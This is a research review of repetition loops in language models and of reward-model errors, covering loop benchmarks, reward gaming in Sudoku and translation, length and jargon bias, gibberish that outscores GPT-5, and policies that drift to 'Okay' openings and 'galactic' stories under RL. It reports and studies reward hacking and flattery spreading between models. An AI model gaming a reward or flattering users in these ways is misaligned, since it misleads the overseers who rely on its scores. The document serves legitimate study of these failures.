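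A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. To check this on one problem, they cut off the student's solution just before its final loop and had both models continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, but none of the teacher's five did. Both models started from the same text, so the difference must have come from the student's weights.

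Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on hard problems and 13% of the time on easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," and they found the answer more often on easy problems.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test of 700 problems designed to provoke loops. It has 100 problems each on square roots, long division, Newton's iteration, Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes, and its instructions forbid skipping steps. Duan and colleagues count numerical loops, in which digits recur, separately from statement loops, in which sentences recur.

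| Model | Kind | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base (before instruction training) | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
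| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | Commercial, reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Commercial, reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops occur in every kind of model, while statement loops occur mainly in open reasoning models. LoopBench is a stress test, and the same models loop far less on ordinary material. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but on 6.7% of the 2025 contest problems.

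Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating statement loops from numerical loops resolves much of the disagreement. In the Qwen3 family, as models grow from 8 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, statement loops fall from 10.4% to 5.4% to 4.3% while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 22.0% to 26.4%, so the total barely changes. Statement loops also become rarer with size in the distilled DeepSeek-Qwen family.

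They also find no link between looping and distillation, and point to a distilled 8-billion-parameter model that looped less than Qwen3-8B. This is compatible with the learning-error explanation, since some student models may learn their teacher's distribution better than others.

Newer models still loop, but the measured rate depends on what counts as repetition. According to *One Byte, One Token* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself in 2 of 10 attempts at a long task in Chinese, but in none of 3 attempts in another trial. A stricter criterion that counted only loops and repeated whole sentences gave a rate of 4–6%. In tests by Pipis and colleagues, counting any sequence of 10 tokens that appeared 10 times would have raised OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed repeatedly.

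A loop usually continues until the response reaches its length limit, so even a low rate of looping can waste a lot of computation. In *DharmaOCR*, a single looping request could nearly double the computing time for a set of requests.

### Loops that don't need self-reinforcement

Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task to find out how learning errors lead to loops. A starting point leads to a hub with five outgoing paths, one of which leads to the goal. The training examples are walks that step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Every step is easy to learn except the choice of path at the hub.

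A model that cannot tell the five paths apart divides the 0.7 probability of going forward among them, so each gets 0.14. Jumping back, still at 0.3, becomes the most probable move. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the start every time it reaches the hub, even though the training walks went forward more than twice as often. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. In their experiment, greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, while picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. With shorter paths, the model learned to pick the right one and the loops almost disappeared.

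A higher temperature broke the loops, but the model still could not identify the right path, so accuracy rose only to about the level of chance. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, accuracy at temperature 1 reached 72%. Walks averaged 67 steps, compared with the 25 a perfect learner would need.

In another version, the training walks chose a path at random at the hub and returned to the start after a wrong one. This is easy to learn, since each path should get a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities deviated slightly from 0.2, and the deviations persisted from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, the model took its most probable path about 12 times per trial on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. At every higher temperature tested, accuracy was about 99%.

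Pipis and colleagues tested whether the model favoured a path because its context already contained that choice (self-reinforcement). They looked at the second most probable path, which greedy decoding never takes. It stayed the same between consecutive visits 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the most probable path. The second path's persistence cannot come from copying an earlier selection, so at least part of the effect comes from the learned probabilities.

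Something similar happened in a real solution by OpenThinker3-1.5B. In a problem about eight-digit numbers, the model made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake several more times.

Self-reinforcement did appear in the artificial task when the training data contained loops. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the hub. With those examples, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop continued, while without them it stayed roughly constant. A small amount of repetitive training text may be enough to make loops hard to leave, although real reasoning involves many more possible steps than this task.

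### What happens when a loop begins

Duan and colleagues examined the start of loops in two open models, a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-8B. They tracked entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over possible next tokens. Entropy fluctuated during normal reasoning but fell sharply towards zero at the start of a loop. The models' internal activations for the same token also became nearly identical from one cycle to the next.

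In statement loops, the model began repeating ideas before it repeated words. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the network's internal state. Before any verbatim repetition, the sentences cycled through the same few groups, in different words each time. Many sentences in this phase opened with "But" or "Wait", often retrying a step that had already failed. Numerical loops usually began instead in calculations whose correct digits repeat, such as a long run of zeros.

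A simple classifier was trained on the model's internal states to test whether the early phase, in which ideas repeat, predicts a loop. It predicted 64–76% of statement loops, typically about 40 sentences ahead. It also flagged 24–34% of responses that never looped, so repeated ideas are a warning sign, but many responses recover from them.

This sequence fits an earlier finding by Ivgi and colleagues from 2024, described in the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026). They found that models under growing uncertainty move from correct facts to invented ones, then to degenerate text and finally to verbatim repetition. But a model can also stay in the phase of repeated ideas. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) calls it "doom looping" when a model generates thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it.

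Duan and colleagues argue that loops last because of how the model distributes its attention. Both models gave most of their attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which produces a V shape when plotted. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, they receive most of the attention and make the next repetition more likely. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is observational, because Duan and colleagues measured attention during loops and did not alter it to see whether the loops would stop.

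### Errors and habits that carry over between turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* used planted errors to show that self-conditioning also operates across the turns of a conversation. At every turn, the model had to look up the number attached to a word and add it to a running total.

To check whether the length of the conversation alone lowered accuracy, the researchers also tested models on records with no errors. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 on these records, but their accuracy still fell when the record contained mistakes. Larger size therefore solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Deleting the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning.

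Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue whatever is in the context, or that it may have helped that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation history. The second possibility would help explain why bad earlier answers don't affect reasoning models, yet the models can still get stuck in loops within a single chain of thought, where all their previous text stays in the context.

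Style can carry over as well. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each response into numbers that represent its content and style, then removed the part due to the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its responses moved towards a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the models had no assigned sides and when the runs were repeated. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, but they reflect broad tendencies, and the text in them is usually varied.

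When two different models debated, they ended up 24% closer together on average than when each debated itself. The influence was often uneven. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than they otherwise would. Models that flattered a lot when talking to themselves tended to make their partners more flattering. Verbal habits can therefore spread through the context alone, without training, though another language model scored these traits.

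Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 report that, in more than 90% of conversations, copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic exchanges with a tiny vocabulary. One proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone.

### The unanswered question of where a pattern came from

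These experiments show that generation can sustain a pattern, but none of them varied a reward, so they don't show where the pattern comes from. GPT-2, Xu and colleagues' Wikipedia model and the small transformers in the path task all looped without being trained on a reward.

Comparing released models gives only hints about the effect of later training. Statement loops are rare in Qwen3-8B-base and six times as common in Qwen3-8B, but the training that separates the two changed many things at once. The Phi-4 reasoning models allow a closer comparison. At temperature 0, the version trained by imitation looped in 43% of responses, and the version with a small amount of reinforcement learning added looped in 45%. Light reinforcement learning therefore made little difference to loops in Phi-4, but this comparison doesn't show the effect of longer training or of a reward that favours a particular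 phrase.

Xu and colleagues found that sentences with a higher initial probability had stronger self-reinforcement, so a reward error that made a phrase more probable might also make it more likely to repeat. But they compared different sentences within one model, and raising one sentence's probability through training may not have the same effect.

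## Tests of reward models: which defective texts score well

Researchers who compared the scores of sound and defective texts have found reward models that favour padding, stock phrases and even gibberish. Some reward models penalize repetition, some barely react to it, and some give very high scores to texts full of it.

### How a reward model comes to favour a defect

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three causes:

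- *Label noise.* Labellers systematically approve some kind of bad text.
- *Naturally occurring spurious correlation.* The labels are right, but an irrelevant feature happens to accompany good text in the data.
- *Covariate shift.* The policy starts to write kinds of text that are missing from the reward model's training data, so nothing in the data determines how they should score.

A controlled study of these causes used Sudoku as a writing task. A valid Sudoku is a 9×9 grid in which no row, column or 3×3 box contains the same number twice. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells and writes the rest. A program can check any grid, so the true quality of the output is always known.

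In the label noise experiment, the reward model learned from 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did. The reward was the model's estimate of the probability that a grid is valid. The reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

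Pang and colleagues then trained a generator on this reward. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid at any point in training, even though its average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% were valid. About 85% of its grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the reference solutions. A generator that imitated the 500,000 grids labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time, despite learning from the same wrong labels.

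Wrong labels on 0.05% of the data were enough to ruin the generator. The reward model's high accuracy did not reveal the problem, because so few of the held-out grids ended in 7.

A likely explanation for such a large increase is that writing a 7 in the last cell is much easier to learn than solving a Sudoku. The reweighting formula for the optimal policy doesn't explain the increase. If the starting policy was as good as the imitation baseline, most of its grids already scored about as well as a grid ending in 7, so the odds of a final 7 would rise by only about a third at the exact optimum.

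In one translation experiment, a naturally occurring correlation led a model to overuse ellipses. Experts had marked the errors in English translations of Chinese texts, and a reward model learned to score each token by whether it was likely to be part of an error. The experts had found no error in 98.3% of ellipses. After training with this reward model, a translator used an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a translator trained by imitation.

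In another run, the favoured token was "conduct". It made up 0.01% of the tokens in the data, but about 95% of its occurrences were free of errors. The translator began to write phrases such as "the many persons have been able to conduct attention". A third run produced "in accordance with" far too often. All these runs used a KL penalty with a β of 0.1. The reward was a sum over tokens, so each occurrence could add its own bonus. In the worked example, a tic spreads furthest under this condition.

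In one of the covariate shift experiments, Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. Only 58 of the 247,157 human-rated translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-token sequences were repeats. Among the translator's versions of long passages, highly repetitive ones averaged 42.7 on BLEURT and those with little repetition averaged 42.3. Both the score and the amount of repetition rose during training, even with a large KL penalty.

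Repetition barely changed BLEURT's scores here, but that alone doesn't explain why repetition increased. Training may have made loops more likely for some other reason, without the reward penalizing them. The experiment did not measure whether one repetition had become more likely to lead to another.

Covariate shift can also make text too short instead of padding it. When Pang and colleagues trained a summarizer to be faithful to its sources, more than 90% of its summaries shrank to two tokens or fewer. The reward model's training data had contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. All these experiments used small, specialized models, and the researchers meant them to show that such failures occur, not how common they are.

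### Length and padding

The best-known reward error is a preference for longer responses. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured it by generating eight responses to the same prompt and correlating their lengths with their scores. The correlation was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

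The human and automatic labels used to train these reward models favoured length much less than the models did. The longer response had won 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of comparisons in the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues traced the models' stronger preference for length to their training. The models learned little from most pairs and became confident mostly on pairs where the longer response had won. When they were confidently wrong, the shorter response had usually won.

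A reward based only on length worked nearly as well as a learned one. On general questions, a policy trained to approach a target length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, while a policy trained on the learned reward won 58%. On conversations, the length-trained policy won 64% and the other won 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour longer responses, so the results may partly reflect a bias shared by the reward and the judges.

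Newer reward models have a much weaker length bias, and some score shorter answers higher. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of that correct answer, nearly three times as long. A reward model with no length bias would rank the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

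The oldest of the five reward models, based on DeBERTa, scored the correct answer above a wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did so less often, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. On open-ended prompts, the correlation between length and score for responses to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models.

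*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a somewhat higher correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The longest response had the top score for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation pools all the prompts, so it may partly reflect differences between prompts and is not directly comparable with the figures for responses to a single prompt. Removing a length bias can shift optimization pressure onto another feature, such as a confident tone.

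Length is only a rough measure of padding, since a long answer may be full of useful detail. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested padding more directly. They used a language model to make responses wordier, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. They scored each pair with four open reward models, asked three commercial language models to judge the pairs, and collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature.

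The reward models favoured the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs and the list in 89.5%. People mostly shared the preference for lists, but for vagueness and jargon the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Averaged across the features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with human choices.

The cause again seems to be a small imbalance in the training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, labellers chose that response 54.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly strong preference for vague or technical filler from people who don't much like it, even if the model no longer favours length itself.

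### Familiar text

Some reward errors come from the labellers' own preferences. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to predict, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its probability under a base model, and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

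Here r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response wins.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. The response to which the base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. A response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in likelihood went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

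They also checked four preference datasets with five smaller base models. These models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

The exponent is greater than 1, so likely responses gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. If α and β are equal, for example, a response that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes four times as likely. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or story openings, the policy settles on the few most conventional ones.

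Even a perfect reward model would reproduce the labellers' preference for familiar text, because its task is to predict their choices. Checking the labels would have removed the error in the Sudoku experiment, but it would not remove this preference, because the labels accurately record what people chose.

The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, so their value of 0.57 can't be used directly in the exponent. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally long, but one averages 0.1 nats more per token, which makes each of its tokens about 10% more likely. By the per-token estimate, its reward is 0.057 higher, and with a β of 0.1, its odds against the other response rise by a factor of 1.8. For responses of 100 tokens, using 0.57 directly in the exponent would give a factor of more than 10²⁴.

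Matching on correctness also does not control for other kinds of quality. Clear, well-organized text may be both more likely and more helpful, and if so, part of α reflects good judgement.

Typicality bias could explain stock phrases, but it explains loops less well. Taken literally, the formula would give a loop a large bonus, because a language model soon assigns a repeated sentence a probability close to 1. But α was estimated from ordinary responses, so the formula may not apply to loops, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both very low and very high likelihoods. The same paper reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

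Fine-tuning can make a model's output less conventional. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, three of four models typically gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to the human rate. The models were trained to imitate varied answers and weren't rewarded for giving the most familiar one.

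Reward models also have stylistic biases that are harder to trace to labellers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The models overvalued common tokens, but their rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. Fein and colleagues found that scores are higher or lower depending on how closely a response resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. A tic that raises a response's score under one reward model may therefore not raise it under another.

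### Gibberish that outscores good answers

*reWordBench* (2025) reports that leading reward models can fall below chance accuracy after small edits that should not change which response is better. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues looked for much larger errors by searching for meaningless text that scores as high as possible.

In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train a language model to raise a reward model's score, but scrambled its output before scoring, so the reward model received nonsense. The training used only the scores and had no access to the reward model's internals. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers then compared eight gibberish responses with answers from GPT-5. They repeated the experiment on a reward model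 based on Qwen.

| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer | Average score, Qwen-based reward model | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Optimized gibberish, first scrambling method | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized gibberish, second scrambling method | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

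The low scores for random tokens show that these reward models don't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. Scrambling alone didn't produce high scores either. With the second method, the average score from the Llama-based model was −18.15 before training, so the high scores came from the search.

The winning texts are highly repetitive. One response to a question about the worst part of being a graduate student repeats a reserved marker token and the Czech word for "everything" among fragments of other languages. It scored +36.50, while GPT-5's answer scored +28.75. A supposed story about a girl and her dog consists largely of repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", and scored +43.75.

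Most of the increase in score came at the end of the responses, rather than in small amounts from each repeated fragment. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the first scrambling method to different lengths and scored them again with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and the average was about +7 at 1,792 tokens. Including the last 256 tokens raised it above +30.

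The researchers interpret this as a dependence on length. But cutting a response also removes its ending, and the search had scored only whole responses, so something near the end might matter more than the length. Either way, the result is very different from the additive bonus in the worked example. A policy whose responses grew gradually more repetitive would gain little reward until they were close to the full pattern.

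Zhang and colleagues showed that a leading reward model makes very large errors. They did not show that a model would find these errors in normal training, because their search had no KL penalty and explored text outside ordinary language. Unlike Kwa and colleagues in their search for high-scoring strings, they did not measure how likely their texts would be under an ordinary reference model.

The optimal-policy formula shows roughly how much a KL penalty would protect against gibberish. The best gibberish scores about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. With a β of 0.02, one such text could be as likely as all ordinary answers combined only if its log-probability under the reference model were above about −1,315 nats. Over 2,048 tokens, that requires an average probability of at least 53% per token.

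Text made of unrelated fragments would be far less likely than that. A text that mostly repeats itself might be likely enough, because frozen models give repeated tokens very high probabilities, even when the repeated string is random. Self-reinforcement could therefore make a high-scoring but meaningless text probable enough for its reward to outweigh the penalty. Nobody has shown this for the texts in the study, and the threshold is only approximate because GRPO rescales rewards.

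One experiment with the same Llama-based reward model suggests that ordinary training can avoid such extremes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 600 steps and a β of 0.02. Without a length penalty, factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed at the starting model's level in four repeated runs. A policy that had turned to gibberish could not have kept its accuracy, but milder tics could still have appeared because these measures would not detect them.

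### Do reward models ignore repetition?

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* found that a reward model could recognize repetition, although the gibberish and BLEURT results might suggest otherwise. The model had about 7 billion parameters, was based on GPT-J, and was trained on Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to, then switch it off and see how the score changes.

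Two of the features responded to repeated text, one of them mainly to punctuation after a repetition. Switching them off raised the score, so they normally lower it. Across five questions and four paraphrases of each answer, the effect was largest for exact repeats, small for paraphrases, and absent for the comparison answers. Adding more features to these two still left part of the penalty unexplained.

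The same reward model favoured several stock phrases. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the answer's score, as did saying that the user was right and the model was wrong. The reward model also strongly penalized web addresses. A reader of the study found that in training pairs where only one response contained "https://", that response lost 940 times and won 199 times. This looks like the kind of naturally occurring correlation that Pang and colleagues describe.

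This evidence comes from one weak reward model. All the test prompts were shorter than 100 tokens, and the search for features used only the 2,000 training pairs with the largest score differences. The evidence is still enough to reject the general claim that reward models ignore repetition. More plausibly, they learn to penalize the kinds of repetition found in their training data, and the penalty may not extend to other kinds. BLEURT's training data contained hardly any highly repetitive translations, and the repeated fragments in the gibberish study were unlike anything people normally write.

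Judges may be similarly insensitive to repeated wording, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests that policies trained on them exploit this. The small effect for paraphrases matters because verbal tics and early statement loops usually vary their wording. A reward model could penalize copied sentences heavily and still barely penalize either of these.

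## Training against a reward model: what policies come to write

A reward model can contain errors that training never exploits, because a policy has to produce a high-scoring text before an update can reinforce it. Researchers learn which errors matter in practice by training a policy against a reward model and examining what it writes.

### Early runs and the overoptimization curve

Ziegler and colleagues produced an early example by accident. During one run, a bug in their code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have made the text incoherent, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the output stayed fluent. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. The cause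 is unusually clear in this case, and the run shows that a policy can converge on one kind of content while its grammar stays intact.

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) deliberately overoptimized a summarizer. They trained policies to different distances from the reference model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the distance grew, people's ratings first rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted steady improvement. Published samples from a heavily optimized policy follow almost the same template for unrelated posts and repeat the same misspellings. A typical summary describes someone stubbornly doing or avoiding something, followed by three question marks, a claim that this is "negatively effecting" their progress, and a plea for help.

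Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model labelled comparisons, other reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized policies on the learned scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score fits two simple formulas:

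picking the best of n samples: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b describe the early gain and the later loss, and they differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain disappears at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models delayed the fall. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so in these experiments it worked much like early stopping.

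These formulas describe only scores, so different changes in the text could produce the same curve. A policy could pad its answers, as the length bias of older reward models would encourage, or converge on a single phrase.

### Replies that open with "Okay" and stories with the word "galactic"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record of the text that policies come to write. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks that no program can check. In the first, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, the policy writes a short story from a prompt, and the reward model learned from people's preferences between stories.

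Each run used a variant of GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 prompts at every step. The researchers estimated true quality with two outside benchmarks, both graded by language models. MindEval simulates conversations with patients and scores the counsellor from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing scores stories from 0 to 100.

One run on each task used the reward model alone. A second run added penalties that another language model wrote as training went on.

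| | Reward model only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Counselling, reward model's score over the same steps | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Stories, reward model's score over the same steps | 12.19 | 10.93 |

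With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues. The researchers then ran the same held-out prompts through checkpoints from different stages of training. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", although the 971 prompts covered all kinds of subjects.

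The counselling replies also became longer and more formulaic. In one conversation, a patient says that meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream made them smile. The reward-only policy's reply praises the patient's framing, wrongly describes the story as a memory of a first date, and then offers a choice of other topics. One of MindEval's five grades measures whether the language is natural and free of repeated phrases and templates. This grade fell from 3.29 to 2.52 between the best checkpoint and the end of training, which accounts for about half of the total decline across the five grades.

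Self-reinforcement within the reply can't explain the "Okay" result, because the word comes first. The earlier counsellor turns in the training conversations came from a dataset, so the only text of its own that the policy had in context was its reasoning. Training on the reward must therefore have made the opening more common, either directly or through the reasoning.

The "galactic" result is harder to interpret. The measurement counts stories that contain the word at least once, so it doesn't show how often the word recurs within a story. Even several occurrences would not prove that one led to the next, because "galactic" is an ordinary word in a story set in space.

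It is also uncertain whether the word "galactic" itself raises the reward model's score, because Baldo and colleagues did not score the same story with and without it. Their other run on stories suggests that grand stakes raise the score. By step 40, the model that wrote the penalties had identified high-scoring stories that turned modest premises into cosmic ones, including one about a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. If high stakes do raise the score, "galactic" may appear only because it is a word that stories with high stakes tend to use.

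### The same patterns in the reasoning

The policy writes a chain of thought before each response. The reward model scores only the response, but the chain of thought also changed during training. The story task's prompts come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to posted prompts. The share of chains of thought that named this forum rose from 1% to 59% when the policy was trained against the reward model alone.

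Baldo and colleagues point out that the response is conditioned on the reasoning, so patterns that earn reward in responses may transfer to the reasoning. One way this could happen is that naming the forum helps the policy write the kind of story that the reward model scores highly. The mention would then raise the reward through the text that follows, as the theory of the optimal policy allows.

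The mention might also have no effect on the story and gain probability only because it shares the advantage of the good stories that follow it. Deleting the mention from the trained policy's reasoning and having the policy write the story again would distinguish the two explanations. If the new stories scored as well as before, the mention was not improving them. The researchers did not try this, so the rise to 59% shows that patterns can spread in text that nobody scores, but not how they spread.

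### Penalties written during training

The second run on each task changed the reward while training was under way, which makes it a partial test of whether the reward causes the patterns. Every five steps, a large language model received 32 recent rollouts, with labels showing which had scored above the average for their prompt. It looked for bad habits in the high-scoring ones and wrote a short description of each. The system kept a proposal only if the habit appeared in rollouts for at least two prompts and no existing penalty already covered it. A smaller model then checked every new rollout against the list, and each match lowered the reward by 0.5:

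reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of matching penalties

The system dropped a penalty once no sampled rollout matched it. Over 200 steps, it accepted 20 different penalties for counselling and 15 for stories.

"Okay" openings at first spread just as they had under the reward model alone, and declined only after a penalty explicitly covered them. In the counselling run, a penalty on filler openings such as "Okay, so" was added at step 47. This is good evidence that the reward was driving the increase, because the starting model and task were the same and the decline followed the change in the reward. The penalty outweighs the reward model's preference but doesn't remove it, and the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.

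The researchers had a language model check both final policies' replies to held-out conversations for all 20 counselling habits. More than 90% of the reward-only policy's replies showed at least one habit, and the average was over four per reply. The policy trained with penalties averaged below two. The comparison somewhat favours the second policy, because the same language model supplied the penalties during its training, and a policy can learn to avoid detection without giving up the habit.

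Some of the 20 habits also overlap. Five of them describe unrequested explanations of psychology or of why an exercise works. The check for duplicates may have missed the overlap, or the policy may have moved its explanations to new places after each penalty. An average of four habits per reply could therefore mean only two or three underlying ones.

GLM 5.2, the model that wrote the penalties, also graded the conversations in MindEval, so Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade them again. All three models scored the policy trained with penalties higher at the end of training, by 0.45, 0.46 and 0.64 points. No people rated the replies, and each condition had only one run.

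The list for stories includes two forms of degenerate text: foreign characters and malformed words in the middle of sentences. The penalty writer reported both at step 15, after finding them in stories that scored above average. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't give higher scores for such fragments, because a garbled word in an otherwise good story shares the story's positive advantage.

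The other is a refrain, which the penalty writer reported at step 90 in stories that copied a line from the prompt and repeated it throughout. This is the most likely of the habits on the two lists to involve self-reinforcement, since the copied line is already in the context and every repetition adds another example to copy. The researchers didn't measure whether one repetition made the next more likely.

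### Letting the reward model read earlier replies

A reward model that scores single replies cannot detect when a policy opens every reply with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues therefore ran a version of the counselling task in which the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a patient played by another language model. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the rollout's reward was the average of these scores.

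The result was similar. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. With penalties, the score stayed high. Some of the habits that the penalty writer found had also appeared before, such as asking several questions at once or giving the patient a list of answers to choose from.

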